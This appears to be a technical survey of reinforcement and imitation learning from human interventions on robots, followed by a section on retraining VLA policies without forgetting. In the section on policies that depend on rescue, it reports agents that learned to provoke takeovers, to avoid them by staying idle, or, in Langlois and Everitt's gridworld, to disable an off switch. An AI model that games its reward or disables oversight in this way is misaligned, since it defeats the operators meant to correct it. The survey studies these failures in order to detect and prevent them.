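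RLIF gives a reward of −1 to the step just before an intervention begins and 0 to every other step, then trains on all the data, including the steps under human control. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a state is worth about −0.90 if a single takeover follows 10 steps later, −0.37 if it follows 100 steps later, and 0 if none follows. The penalty therefore also lowers the value of earlier actions that led to the takeover. Unlike HIL-SERL, RLIF needs no classifier to recognise a finished task.

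RLIF does assume that the decision to intervene reflects how well the policy is doing. In Luo and colleagues' model, the operator intervenes with probability

β if Q_ref(s, a_H) > Q_ref(s, a_π) + δ, and 1 − β otherwise.

Here Q_ref is the operator's judgement of how well the task will go, a_H is the action the operator would take, and a_π is the policy's action. The operator tolerates a difference of up to δ, and β is close to 1 (e.g. 0.95). The model separates judgement from skill because someone may recognise bad driving without being a good driver.

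The theoretical result depends on this separation. Let G_H be how far the operator's own actions fall short of the best possible policy, and G_ref how far a policy based on the operator's judgement falls short. Then

shortfall of RLIF ≤ min(G_ref, G_H) + δε / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount and ε measures how often the learned policy disagrees with the operator's actions or judgement. The corresponding bound for DAgger has G_H in place of the minimum. An operator with good judgement and poor control could therefore hold back DAgger but not RLIF. The proof assumes that the operator applies the same standard in every state.

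Luo and colleagues tested this in simulation with programmed operators of varying skill. The table shows the results with the weakest operators, on a scale where a good reference policy scores 100.

| Task | Operator's own score | HG-DAgger | RLIF, random interventions | RLIF, interventions based on judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate a pen in a robot hand | 10 | 29 | 28 | 64 |
| Two-legged walking | 20 | 12 | 19 | 103 |
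| One-legged hopping | 15 | 25 | 75 | 108 |

In these walking results, however, the operator had poor control but excellent judgement, which came from a policy that scored about 110. RLIF's score fell from 103 to 67 when the judgement came from a policy that scored about 60, and to 34 when it came from one that scored about 10. RLIF can greatly outperform its operator, but only if the operator can recognise good performance. Random interventions also worked fairly well for hopping, so the timing of interventions does not fully explain the hopping result.

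Luo and colleagues also tested RLIF on a real robot arm with a human operator, starting from five imperfect demonstrations per task. After six rounds and about 20 minutes, the arm fitted a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm in all 20 trials. After seven rounds of cloth unfolding, it succeeded in 95% of trials.

### Proxy Value Propagation

A third method, *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025), uses both the timing of the intervention and the operator's actions. During a takeover, it trains Q(s, a) towards +1 for the operator's action and −1 for the policy's proposed action at the same moment. At every step, it also trains Q towards γ · max Q(s′, a′), which spreads the labels to earlier states. HIL-SERL uses a similar target but includes a reward. The AIM gate, which decides when the robot should ask for help, uses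 similar labels with the signs reversed.

A simpler idea is to give a reward of +1 for every human-controlled step, but in Peng and colleagues' early experiments this taught the policy to misbehave so that a person would take over. They couldn't offset this with a reward of −1 for the overridden action because the robot never carried out that action, so there was no next state from which to calculate its value.

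In a driving simulator with human operators, Proxy Value Propagation reached an unassisted success rate of 86% after about 14,600 human-controlled steps. IWR reached 47% after 35,800, and HACO, which penalizes the policy for takeovers, reached 14% after 19,200. Without the spreading step, Proxy Value Propagation reached 22%. The method relies on the operator's actions being good, so it is less suitable than RLIF when corrections are clumsy.

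### Many bad policies avoid interventions

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, argue that avoiding interventions is usually not enough to define a task. Interventions rule out some behaviour, but a robot can avoid them without doing anything useful.

In their argument, each policy is described by how often it takes each action in each state. The set of all possible policies forms a solid shape with flat faces. The intervention rate is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so the policies with the lowest rate make up one face of the shape. That face may be a single corner, an edge or something much larger.

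Suppose a robot holding a cup can place it on a shelf, keep holding it or drop it, and every policy is some mixture of these behaviours. If the operator presses the stop button only when the robot drops the cup, every policy that never drops it has an intervention rate of zero. The success rates of these policies range from zero, if the robot always keeps holding the cup, to 100%, if it always places it. If the operator also stops the robot for standing still, only the policy that always places the cup has an intervention rate of zero.

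Pronovost and colleagues therefore measure how informative an intervention rule is by how much task performance can vary across the face. RLIF's theory keeps this variation small by assuming that the operator judges every state by how well the task will go, but a real operator might watch closely near danger and pay little attention elsewhere.

They demonstrate the problem in Lunar Lander, a simulated game in which a spacecraft must land on a pad. Their programmed operator stopped the craft whenever it descended too fast near the ground. RLIF learned to stay away from the ground, so the craft avoided interventions but never landed. Its behaviour also varied a lot between training runs, as one would expect if many policies satisfy the objective equally well.

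### RIFT: staying close to the earlier policy

If interventions leave many policies to choose from, something else has to decide between them. Pronovost and colleagues use the robot's earlier policy π₀, typically cloned from demonstrations. Their method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), looks for the policy π that maximises the expected value of

Σ γᵗ [−φ(sₜ, aₜ) − ω · KL(π(sₜ) ‖ π₀(sₜ))]

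where φ is the probability of an intervention, the KL term measures how much the new policy's choices differ from the old one's, and ω sets how much that difference matters.

In the cup example, suppose π₀ places the cup 40% of the time, holds it 10% and drops it 50%. With ω = 0.2 and a single decision, RIFT's best policy places the cup 79% of the time, holds it 20% and drops it less than 1%. RLIF's learning algorithm favours variety among the actions other than dropping, so it would place and hold the cup about equally often. But if π₀ placed the cup 10% of the time and held it 40%, RIFT would place it 20% of the time and do worse than RLIF.

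Pronovost and colleagues prove that RIFT's policy has a lower intervention rate than π₀, unless π₀ already has the lowest rate possible. The proof requires that

- training finds the exact optimum,
- the policy can represent any mixture of actions in any state,
- the chance of an intervention depends only on the current state and action.

The guarantee covers interventions but not task success. Pronovost and colleagues also prove that whenever several policies tie for the fewest interventions, no fixed rule for choosing among them is best for every task. As a test, they built a π₀ that had learned only to avoid interventions. It succeeded nearly half the time, and RIFT barely changed that rate because this π₀ contained no further information about the task.

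In most experiments, a programmed operator stopped the robot whenever its action was worse than the best one by more than a threshold. Lower thresholds gave a stronger signal. RLIF did well with strong signals but got worse as they weakened, while RIFT consistently improved on π₀. The gap between RIFT and RLIF was widest when the signal was weak and π₀ was good. In Lunar Lander, RIFT learned to land.

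Pronovost and colleagues also made the interventions late or unreliable:

| Interventions | RLIF success | RIFT success |
|---|---|---|
| On time | 62% | 99% |
| 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Operator misses 99% of the steps that call for a stop | 20% | 95% |
| False alarms in about 90% of episodes | 67% | 91% |
| False alarms in about 99% of episodes | 59% | 61% |

Missed stops only weaken the penalty. False alarms do more harm because they end the attempt, so the policy gets less experience of what comes later.

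Engineers who use RIFT also have to avoid treating a stop as the end of the task during training, because the policy then loses all the reward it could have earned afterwards. When Pronovost and colleagues trained this way, the policy learned to avoid stops even with no penalty for them, and its success rate collapsed. They therefore estimate the value of the state after the stop as if the attempt had continued.

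No people took part in these experiments, and RLIF received only stop signals. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, RLIF also trained on the operator's actions. The operator of their real robot intervened whenever the policy seemed to be doing badly, which may have made the signal strong enough to teach the whole task. This is another reason for an intervention protocol to cover stalls as well as danger. If the operator takes over when the robot stalls, the robot can't avoid interventions by doing nothing.

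### Keeping operator habits out of the reward

RLIF and RIFT penalize every intervention, but some interventions reflect the operator's habits more than any real risk. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (Yin, Zhang et al., 2026) tries to limit the influence of such habits in WHIRL, a system for a robot arm with a 16-joint hand. WHIRL has an ordinary reward for completing the task and trains a residual policy on top of a frozen cloned one. It also trains a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after an action, including the probability p that the operator will be in control at the next step.

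WHIRL uses p when it updates the residual policy, by favouring actions with a high value of

r − α₁d − α₂p − α₃u

where r is the predicted reward, d is the probability that the attempt will end, u is the model's uncertainty and the α terms are weights. However, Yin and colleagues keep p out of both the reward and the value function, because it predicts what the operator will do and not what the task costs.

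Suppose a cautious operator always takes over when the hand gets close to a drawer handle. If predicted takeovers lowered the reward, the value function would pass that penalty back to every state on the way to the handle, and reaching for the drawer could get a low value. In WHIRL, p directly discourages only actions that are likely to lead to a takeover at the next step. The operator's habits can still influence the policy, but they don't change the estimate of the task's value, so the value function can still learn that opening the drawer earns a reward.

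Across five real tasks, WHIRL's unassisted success rate was 15 to 30 percentage points higher than that of a similar system without the world model. On picking up and placing an object, the success rate over 30 trials was 90% with the world model and 60% without it. By the end of training on the drawer task, the operator controlled 1.8% of steps, compared with 11.3% without the world model. The world model also helps to train the value function, so these comparisons don't isolate the benefit of predicting takeovers. Each result also comes from one training run with one operator, who followed a fixed rule for when to take over, so it is unclear how well WHIRL would work with operators who have different habits.

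## Policies that depend on being rescued

RLIF penalises interventions to teach a robot what to avoid. Some other training methods need a penalty because, if an operator always rescues the robot, the policy can learn to get into trouble as a way to finish the task.

Two other problems can also make a robot work well only until the operator leaves. The policy may never have experienced the results of its own failures, because somebody always stepped in first. Or the policy may have learned nothing wrong, and the reported success rate includes the operator's help. The remedies differ, so engineers need to find out which problem they have.

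### HACO's takeover cost

The clearest example of a policy that learned to bring on rescue comes from a driving simulator. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, trained a car without giving it any reward for reaching its destination. An operator sat at a steering wheel and took over when the car was heading for danger. Their method, HACO, looks for the policy that maximises the average of

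Q(s, a) + H(π) − Q_int(s, a)

Here Q is a substitute for a task reward, H measures how varied the policy's actions are and encourages exploration, and Q_int is the expected penalty for future takeovers.

Q gets its values from the takeovers. At each step under operator control, training pushes down the difference

Q(s, a_π) − Q(s, a_H)

so the operator's action a_H gains value and the policy's rejected action a_π loses it. A second update, which applies at every step, moves Q(s, a) towards γ · Q(s′, a′) plus a bonus for variety, where a′ is the policy's own next action. This spreads the values to earlier states. But since all the positive value starts at takeovers, places where the operator tends to take over can look like good places to be. Peng and colleagues had the same trouble when they gave a reward of +1 for every human-controlled step.

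The takeover cost is there to counteract this. It compares the directions of the two actions:

C = 1 − (a_π · a_H) / (‖a_π‖ ‖a_H‖)

The cost is 0 if the actions point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. Each action consists of steering and acceleration. If the policy chooses (0.5, 0.5) and the operator chooses (−0.5, 0.5), they agree about accelerating but steer in opposite directions, and the cost is 1. The formula ignores the size of the actions, so if the policy brakes gently and the operator brakes hard, the cost is 0, even though the gentle braking might have caused a crash.

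HACO charges C only at the first step of a takeover, when the policy's action has just prompted the operator to object. Q_int then adds up the expected future costs:

Q_int(s, a) = C(s, a) + γ · E[Q_int(s′, a′)]

A constant cost of 1 per takeover would be simpler, but operators react late. By the time they take over, the policy may already be steering out of danger, and a constant cost would penalize it anyway. The cosine cost is small when the policy's action is similar to the operator's.

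### What happened without the cost

Training took about 50 minutes and 30,000 steps, 8,316 of them under human control. Li, Peng and Zhou then tested each policy without an operator in driving scenes not used in training.

| Version | Unassisted success | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Full HACO | 83% | Drove cautiously and often gave way |
| No takeover cost | 0% | Drove straight towards the edge of the road |
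| Constant cost of 1 | 0% | Stayed where it started |
| Fewer and longer takeovers | 40% | Reached its destination less often |

Li, Peng and Zhou conclude that without a penalty for takeovers, the car learned to make the operator take over all the time. With a constant penalty, it avoided takeovers by doing nothing, much as the simulated spacecraft in RLIF avoided the ground.

These experiments all took place in simulation. Each of the three altered versions had a single training run with one operator, so an unlucky run or an unusual operator could have affected any of the results. The gap between 0% and 83% is very large, but HACO is an extreme case because it has no task reward. Its car lacked the incentive to avoid trouble that a reward for finishing provides.

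Other results suggest that a takeover cost is neither necessary nor sufficient. Proxy Value Propagation, which has no such cost, did much better than HACO in Peng and colleagues' later comparison. HACO also relies on the operator's action being better than the policy's, but Teegavarapu and colleagues found that during human corrections the operator's action had the higher estimated value in only 52% to 70% of cases. Because people tend to step in after a stall, a cost applied at the start of a takeover may penalize an action that had little to do with the problem.

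*HAIM-DRL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) keeps HACO's takeover penalty and adds one for disturbing other traffic. A standard model of how drivers follow each other predicts the speed of the cars behind. When the policy's acceleration passes a set limit, it receives a penalty that depends on the predicted change in those cars' average speed. The full method reached 85% unassisted success. Removing the traffic penalty left success at 85% but increased disturbance to the cars behind, so this penalty does not seem to be what prevents dependence. Removing the takeover penalty cut success to 2%, and the car again headed for the edge of the road. Making the takeover penalty constant also gave 2%, but the car stood still.

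HAIM-DRL weakly confirms HACO's results. It used the same simulator, and a single participant supervised one run of each altered version. The two papers' figures are also surprisingly close for single runs with a human driver. Both report 39.7% success when the operator took over less often.

### Which learning rules reward a rescue

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied a more general question. Reinforcement learning normally assumes that the robot executes the action its policy chose. They replace this assumption with a modified-action decision process, which adds a rule

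P_A(a | π, s)

for the probability that the robot executes action a in state s when its policy is π. The rule could describe an operator who overrides the policy, a safety filter or a damaged motor.

Several learning methods that would otherwise find the same policy can find different ones when there are overrides, because they estimate the value of what happens next differently.

| Learning method | What it uses to value the future | Effect of overrides on the learned policy |
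|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best action available in the next state | None |
| Virtual Sarsa | The action the policy would choose next | None |
| Empirical Sarsa | The action the robot executes next | Accounts for later overrides but not for one at the current step |
| Evolution strategies | The total reward from whole attempts | Accounts for all overrides |

The two methods in the middle are versions of Sarsa, a standard learning rule. Evolution strategies test slightly different policies and keep the changes that earn more reward.

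A method that accounts for overrides can learn to avoid them if they lower the reward, or to cause them if they raise it. Langlois and Everitt tested four methods in a small simulated world where a supervisor could stop the agent before it reached its goal. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies learned to disable the off switch first, while Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left it alone. An operator who rescues the robot raises the reward, so empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies would learn to seek rescue.

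Another test showed a drawback of insensitivity to overrides. The agent could get a small reward by drinking whisky, which made many of its later actions random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank the whisky because they did not account for the loss of control. A robot trained this way could similarly fail to learn to protect its own motors.

The convergence proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa apply to small problems in which a table stores a separate value for every action in every state. They also require the robot to keep executing every action in every state, which it can't do if an operator always prevents the dangerous ones.

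### An example with a car at the edge of the road

Suppose a driving policy earns a reward of 1 for each successful trip. If the car stays in its lane, the trip succeeds 90% of the time. If it drifts to the edge of the road, an operator can recover it with a sharp manoeuvre, and the trip then succeeds 98% of the time. The policy cannot perform this manoeuvre, and if it carries on from the edge without help, the trip succeeds only 30% of the time.

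| How the update values drifting | Staying in lane | Drifting | Choice the policy learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the executed next action, the operator's recovery | 0.90 | 0.98 | Drift |
| By the policy's own next action, carrying on | 0.90 | 0.30 | Stay in lane |
| By the policy's own next action, with the operator's result wrongly logged under it | 0.90 | 0.98 | Drift |

A policy trained with the executed action learns to drift, and its success rate falls to 30% once the operator leaves. If it is trained with its own action instead, it learns to stay in its lane and still succeeds 90% of the time. Q-learning would use the best action the policy can perform at the edge. If the policy later learns to recover as the operator does, drifting will succeed 98% of the time without help.

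The last row shows the effect of a logging mistake. The policy proposes to carry on, the operator overrides it and recovers the car, and the computer stores "carry on" with the successful result. Carrying on now appears to succeed 98% of the time, so the policy learns both to drift and not to correct it. Langlois and Everitt note that even Q-learning accounts for overrides if it is given the action from before the override. The logs therefore need both the proposed and the executed action, as Gao and colleagues also recommend, and the value update should use the executed action for the step just taken.

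Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, where they trained a simulated drone. Their method raises or lowers the probability of each proposed action according to its advantage, but sets the advantage to zero whenever a supervisor has overridden the action, so the policy gets no direct credit for a manoeuvre it did not make. Their value function still learns from everything that happened, including the supervisor's part. This means an action that led to an override could still get credit for the good result that followed, although Conrad and colleagues did not test for this.

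RECAP's value function has a similar weakness with rescued attempts. HABC avoids this weakness by giving the outcome label only to what the policy does after the last intervention.

The theory does not fully explain HACO's failure. HACO's second update uses the policy's own next action, which should make it insensitive to overrides. Li, Peng and Zhou say that Q describes the combined behaviour of the policy and the operator. The first update is a more likely cause because it creates value at takeovers, and using the right next action in the second update does not help if the rewards themselves favour being rescued.

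A penalty for each takeover can reverse the preference in the example. If the penalty is more than 0.08, drifting is worth less than staying in lane, even when the update uses the executed action. The penalty also has to be small compared with the reward for finishing. Early in training, a car might need rescuing on 60% of trips and finish 95% of all trips. With a penalty of 2 per rescue, an average trip would be worth 0.95 − 1.2 = −0.25, which is less than the 0 the car would earn by staying parked.

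HACO's cost does not depend on how long the operator drives. Deng and colleagues instead define an objective for real robots that subtracts a penalty for every step when a human intervenes, so a long rescue is penalized more than a short one. This penalty also discourages the policy from handing over the rest of the task, but it depends on how quickly the operator returns control.

### Why imitation can still copy the mistake

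Behaviour cloning gives a policy no incentive to seek rescue, because its loss does not depend on what happens after an action. A drift that led to a rescue gets no more weight in training than one that led to a crash.

A policy cloned from the whole recording of a rescued attempt learns to drift as the robot did in the seconds before the takeover, so Sirius removes that segment. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a version of HG-DAgger for multiple robots that stores each successful attempt in full but trains only on the operator's action chunks. It also leaves out some chunks around the change of control, when the operator may be hesitating or making abrupt adjustments.

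Filtering by success can bring back the incentive to rely on rescue. Suppose the car drifts in half of its attempts and the engineers clone only the successful ones. With an operator present, 49 of every 100 attempts are successful drifts and 45 are successful trips in lane, so drifting makes up 52% of the new training data. If each round trains only on the latest policy's successes, that share reaches about 70% after ten rounds. Without an operator, it would fall from 50% to 25% after one round. Selecting on the outcome in effect adds a reward to cloning, and the operator's rescues help drifts earn that reward.

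### Failures the policy has never experienced

Suppose the operator rescues the car every time it drifts. The engineers use the policy's own next action and log everything correctly, but no recording shows what happens when the car carries on at the edge. The true value of carrying on is 0.30, but the value function must estimate it from similar situations, most of which ended well because the operator intervened. If the estimate is 0.95, the policy will learn to drift, even though the learning rule gives no credit for rescue.

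This may partly explain why long, successful interventions can inflate HIL-SERL's value estimates, even though its update also uses the policy's own next action.

The obvious remedy is to let some attempts fail where failure does little harm. Engineers can also recreate failures in simulation, so the policy can practice recovering without damaging anything. In *FailPoint-X*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) collected 629 failures by a single VLA policy on simulated household tasks. An operator took over from points near the start of some of these failures and recorded 2,400 successful recoveries. The researchers then retrained the policy in several ways and restarted each version, without help, from failures they had kept out of training.

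Cloning the recoveries raised the share of failures the policy could recover from by 29.4 percentage points compared with the same amount of extra training on ordinary demonstrations. Adding the failed attempts and a value function raised it by only another 1.5 points, which could be due to chance. In this experiment, examples of recovery helped much more than examples of failure. However, the failures all came from a single starting policy, and one person recorded all the recoveries. The value-based version changed both the data and the training method, so its result doesn't isolate the effect of seeing failures.

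### Success rates that include help

If a robot's policy finishes 60 of 100 tasks by itself and an operator rescues another 35, the system's success rate is 95%. Gao and colleagues count any attempt that succeeds after an intervention as assisted, even if the policy performs the last part alone. A company that always keeps an operator on duty may reasonably care about the 95%, but that figure is little help in judging whether the operator could leave.

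The policy's unassisted success rate may be higher than 60%, because it might have recovered by itself in some of the 35 rescued attempts or in the five that failed despite help. Measuring that rate requires running the policy without help.

*Body and Soul* (2026) compares the same robot policy with and without a helper on the same scenes. The helper was a vision-language model, not a person, and it could rewrite the robot's instruction or take over its movements.

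| Result | Scenes | Scenes where the helper took over |
|---|---|---|
| Only the assisted system succeeded | 37 | 15 |
| Only the policy alone succeeded | 11 | 9 |
| Both succeeded | 104 | 5 |
| Both failed | 48 | 36 |

The assisted system succeeded in 141 of 200 scenes (70.5%), while the policy alone succeeded in 115 (57.5%). In the 65 scenes where the helper took over, the assisted system succeeded 20 times and the policy alone 14 times, so counting all 20 as rescues would greatly exaggerate what the takeovers achieved. Some of the other gains had little to do with the helper's judgement. Ten came in scenes with neither a takeover nor a new instruction, and resending the original instruction at fixed times solved nine of those scenes.

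*Recova* (2026) also reports the two rates separately. Across several robot tasks, retraining on corrections raised the policy's average success from 23.8% to 77.5%, and turning on automatic recovery skills raised it to 87.5%. No human helped with the last ten-point gain, but it should be credited to the policy and the recovery skills together.

### Evidence from real robots

There is little direct evidence that real robots learn to seek rescue. No published experiment seems to have trained the same real robot with and without credit for rescues and then compared how often it needed rescuing.

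The indirect evidence is mixed. *ROVE*'s test of penalty timing and PACT's gains from lowering the value of faulty segments both suggest that a successful rescue can inflate the estimated value of the behavior before it. But better value estimates in general could also explain both results, even if no policy learned to bring on a rescue.

With several systems, operators intervene less as training continues, whereas one would expect growing dependence to make them intervene more. *ARMADA* (2025) detects failures automatically and shares control with a human. Its intervention rate on real robots fell by 23.3 percentage points over three rounds of testing, compared with 8.8 points for Sirius. ARMADA had more room to improve because it started with more interventions, as its rewinding needed more human input.

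In *Recova*, takeovers on a mahjong tile-drawing task fell from seven of eight episodes in the first round to none of seven in the fourth. The number of episodes the policy completed rose from one of eight to six of seven. These results are encouraging but cover very few episodes. In a later 14-minute session with four robot stations, the policy completed 22 of 31 episodes, and people controlled the robots 11% of the time.

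Real robots may be less prone to the problem than HACO's car because most start from demonstrations, many have a task reward, and their training often lasts only a few rounds. RIFT's penalty for moving away from the earlier policy would add some protection, provided that policy didn't already depend on help. But engineers who measure success only with an operator present would not notice if a robot learned to rely on rescue.

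### Testing for dependence

**Unassisted trials** are the basic test. Engineers run the policy from a fixed set of starting positions without helping it. Someone can still press an emergency stop, but each stop counts as a failure. Some trials should start from ordinary positions, to show whether the policy gets into trouble, and others from situations that used to need a rescue, to show whether it can now recover. In *FailPoint-X*, the policy that became much better at recovering also had its success rate from normal starts fall by 30 points, so either set of trials alone would have been misleading.

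A second measure is the difference in success rate when the policy runs from the same starting states with and without an operator. In the car example, the policy that stays in its lane succeeds 90% of the time either way, while the one that drifts succeeds 98% of the time with an operator and 30% without. A large gap shows that the system needs its operator but not why, since any weak policy paired with a skilled operator would also produce one.

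Engineers can test whether the policy has learned to bring on rescue by counting how often it gets into trouble from ordinary starts and comparing this with the earlier policy. If it has, the policy in the example would drift more often even as its assisted success rate rose. They can then retrain on the same recordings without giving the policy credit for rescued outcomes. If the new version drifts less, the credit was probably at least part of the cause.

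**Delaying or withholding help** shows what happens after the operator would usually step in. This is only acceptable where failures do little harm, such as in simulation, at low speed or with soft objects. The computer should choose at random which attempts get delayed or no help, so that the operator does not withhold it only in the easy ones. The camera images should not reveal whether help is available, because the policy could learn to behave differently when it is.

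Withholding help also weakens the incentive during training. If the update uses the executed action and the operator rescues a share r of drifts, drifting is worth

0.98r + 0.30(1 − r)

which exceeds 0.90 whenever r is above about 88%. Withholding help from one drift in ten would leave drifting slightly ahead, at 0.91. Withholding it from one in five would reduce its value to 0.84, and the policy would learn to stay in its lane. The *UniIntervene++* scheduler regularly runs the main policy without help for a related reason, to find out whether it has improved.

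**The intervention rate** is useful only next to the unassisted success rate on a fixed set of tasks.

| Intervention rate | Unassisted success | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falling | Rising | The policy is improving |
| Falling | Flat or falling | The operator is waiting longer, or the policy avoids takeovers by doing less |
| Rising | Rising | The robot is getting harder work, or the operator has become stricter |
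| Rising | Falling | The policy is getting worse, possibly because it depends on rescue |

HACO's car with the constant cost would have looked excellent by its intervention rate alone, since a parked car rarely needs rescuing.

The rate also depends on how engineers calculate it. Yin and colleagues divide the operator-controlled steps in the last five episodes by the total steps in those episodes. Suppose four episodes last 100 steps each with no help, and a fifth lasts 600 steps with the operator in control for 300. This method gives 30%, while averaging the five episodes' rates gives 10%. Counting takeovers gives one in five episodes, but doesn't measure how long the operator was in control.

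Paired runs can also reveal failures caused by the help itself. Conrad and colleagues ran their simulated drone through identical situations with and without a temporary override. They excluded collisions during the override or within 15 steps of its end, since the supervisor's bad flying could have caused them. With a standard policy with memory of past observations, 23% of the pairs succeeded without the override and failed with it. One 20-step override did more harm than four 5-step overrides, and clearing the policy's memory at handback made collisions more common. Giving the policy a signal that its previous action had been overridden, along with the action it had proposed, cut the share of such pairs from 23% to 7–14%, depending on how the network used this information.

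## Checking a retrained policy for lost skills

Retraining a policy on corrections can fix one problem and cause another. *FailPoint-X* found that recovery improved but results from normal starts got worse. Engineers will miss a regression like this if they test only the failures they set out to fix.

### How corrections damage working skills

Corrections come from situations where the policy failed, so they contain little about what it already did well. Training on them still changes weights that its other skills depend on, because all of its skills share the same weights. Unless the training batches also contain old data, errors on the old tasks don't affect the loss, so training does nothing to prevent them.

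Narrow data can also teach a policy to ignore its instructions. *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026) describes a VLA fine-tuned on 30 demonstrations of picking up a green cube. The VLA then relied more on the camera images and followed other instructions less well, presumably because every demonstration had the same instruction.

Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, saw a similar effect on a two-armed robot. Training on one-arm tasks made it much worse at two-arm tasks it had already learned. The other arm was idle in the new recordings, so training suppressed its movements.

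Corrections can also conflict with what the policy already does. In *Memory Anchors for Continual Robot Learning* (2026), a robot learned to turn one jar counterclockwise and then another clockwise, starting from the same neutral pose. After training with one replay method, it failed 15 of 20 trials on the second jar by turning it the wrong way. With the paper's proposed method, it turned the jar the wrong way in 3 of 20. Two operators who grasp an object from opposite sides could cause the same conflict, although the experiment did not test this.

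### How much robot policies forget

Zhu, Hong and colleagues trained π0.5 on five real one-arm tasks, one after another, and scored each attempt out of 100 with partial credit. Separate policies for each task averaged 86.9. The policy trained on all five in sequence averaged 31.4 after the fifth task, with 20 on the first task and 0 on the second. On five two-arm tasks, the separate policies averaged 88.0 and the sequentially trained policy averaged 38.3.

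Other experiments found similar losses. In *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control*, fine-tuning on new demonstrations gave 93% success on the new tasks but cut success on earlier ones from 90.8% to 16.6%. In *Dream to Remember*, Tharwat, Nematollahi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a policy on eight simulated tasks in sequence. Average success fell from 63.7% to 11.7%, even though they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

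These experiments taught policies new tasks. Corrections on a task that the policy partly knows should require smaller changes to the policy, so the losses may also be smaller.

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports much better results in simulation, but only when training also included old data. With about 20% of the old data, π0 lost nothing on average and another VLA, GR00T N1.5, lost about 3 percentage points per task. Three smaller policies trained from scratch lost 13 to 25 points. With 2% of the old data, the VLAs lost about 10 to 20 points and the smaller policies lost 40 to 50. With no old data, the two VLAs lost 70 and 75 points on one set of tasks.

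The pretrained model, π0, also relearned quickly. It needed only 6% to 11% of the original training steps to regain its best performance on a task, while a small policy needed 33% to 187%. Much of the skill was evidently still in π0's weights. But relearning used the task's full original dataset, which engineers would have to keep.

Zhu, Hong and colleagues argue that simulated tests make forgetting look milder than it is, because the tasks resemble each other and some may have been in the model's pretraining data. Some studies also scale the robot's actions using statistics from the whole sequence of tasks, including tasks the policy has not yet reached.

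### Replaying old data

Replay mixes old recordings into the new training data. When Zhu, Hong and colleagues drew 20% of training batches from old recordings, the final average rose to 97.2 on both the one-arm and two-arm tasks. Training on all five tasks at once, with the same total number of steps, gave averages of 82.6 and 83.2. They used a single random seed, so the advantage over joint training is less certain than the collapse without replay.

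With just one recording of each earlier task replayed, scores on old one-arm tasks fell by an average of 9 points, compared with 81 without replay. With a larger store, which still held only two recordings per earlier task by the fifth task, scores did not fall on average.

How often training used the old data mattered more. Scores on old tasks fell by 21 points when 5% of batches were old data and by 9 when 10% were. At 50%, scores on old tasks rose, but the policy learned new tasks less well. Replay also lengthens training, since 4,000 steps on new data at a 20% replay rate require 5,000 steps in total.

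When one-arm and two-arm tasks alternated, a rate of 20% was no longer enough. Zhu, Hong and colleagues raised it to 30% and drew two-arm recordings twice as often as one-arm ones. With these changes, the average loss was 2.7 points.

Replay also won't help if the scale of the actions changes. A VLA outputs scaled numbers, which the robot converts into movements. If 1 means 10 cm, an output of 0.5 moves the gripper 5 cm. If engineers recalculate the scale from corrections that are all small, 1 might mean 4 cm, and an output of 0.5 would move the gripper only 2 cm. Zhu, Hong and colleagues got the best results by keeping the first task's scale throughout, though this requires the first task to include a wide enough range of movement.

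Replay isn't always enough, however. In *ACCRUE* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to a sequence of tasks, plain replay ended at a 61% success rate, below the starting VLA's 71%, while the paper's own method reached 96%. Keeping fewer old demonstrations when fine-tuning the VLA also made its results worse.

Engineers who don't have a VLA's original training data can record the policy doing its old tasks before they retrain it. *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control* found that rehearsing such recordings reduced forgetting.

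### SOP's sampler

*SOP* (2026) describes a system that continuously retrains one VLA on data from several robots. Its sampler decides how much old and new data to use. Each of the M tasks gets an equal share, 1/M, of the training data, so a task with many recordings can't crowd out the others. Within each task, the share of new data is

ω = exp(α · L_new) / (exp(α · L_new) + exp(L_old))

where L_new and L_old are the average training losses on new and old data over the last 200 steps, and α is a number above 1 that favours new data. The sampler then keeps ω between 0.2 and 0.8. With four tasks, each task's old data therefore always makes up at least 5% of training.

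Suppose α = 1.5, the loss on new data is 0.9 and the loss on old data is 0.5. The share of new data is then 70%. If both losses were ten times smaller, the share would be 52%, even though their ratio is the same. The 0.8 limit only takes effect when α · L_new exceeds L_old by about 1.4, so the sampler stays close to an even split when losses are small.

A high loss can also mean that the corrections are inconsistent, and the sampler would then draw more of the data that the policy can't fit. The sampler also only protects tasks that are in the training data.

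SOP also freezes the VLA's language model and trains only the vision and action parts. This may reduce forgetting, since the experiments on pretrained VLAs found more of it in the combined vision and language part than in the action part. But SOP didn't test the effect of freezing on its own, and it calls how to learn new skills without losing old ones an open question.

### Restarting from the pretrained model

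To avoid drift, RECAP starts every round from the pretrained policy and value function. A bad change in one round therefore can't carry over to the next through the weights, although the data it produced remains in the dataset. Amin and colleagues report no numbers comparing this with continuing from the previous round.

The drawbacks are having to keep all the data and repeat the training. Each round took an average of about 200 hours of computing on an H100, a data-centre chip, and ranged from 20 to 520 hours.

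Restarting also doesn't protect skills outside the new training data. Amin and colleagues train a separate policy for each task and test it on that task, so their results don't show how much of the pretrained model's general ability remains.

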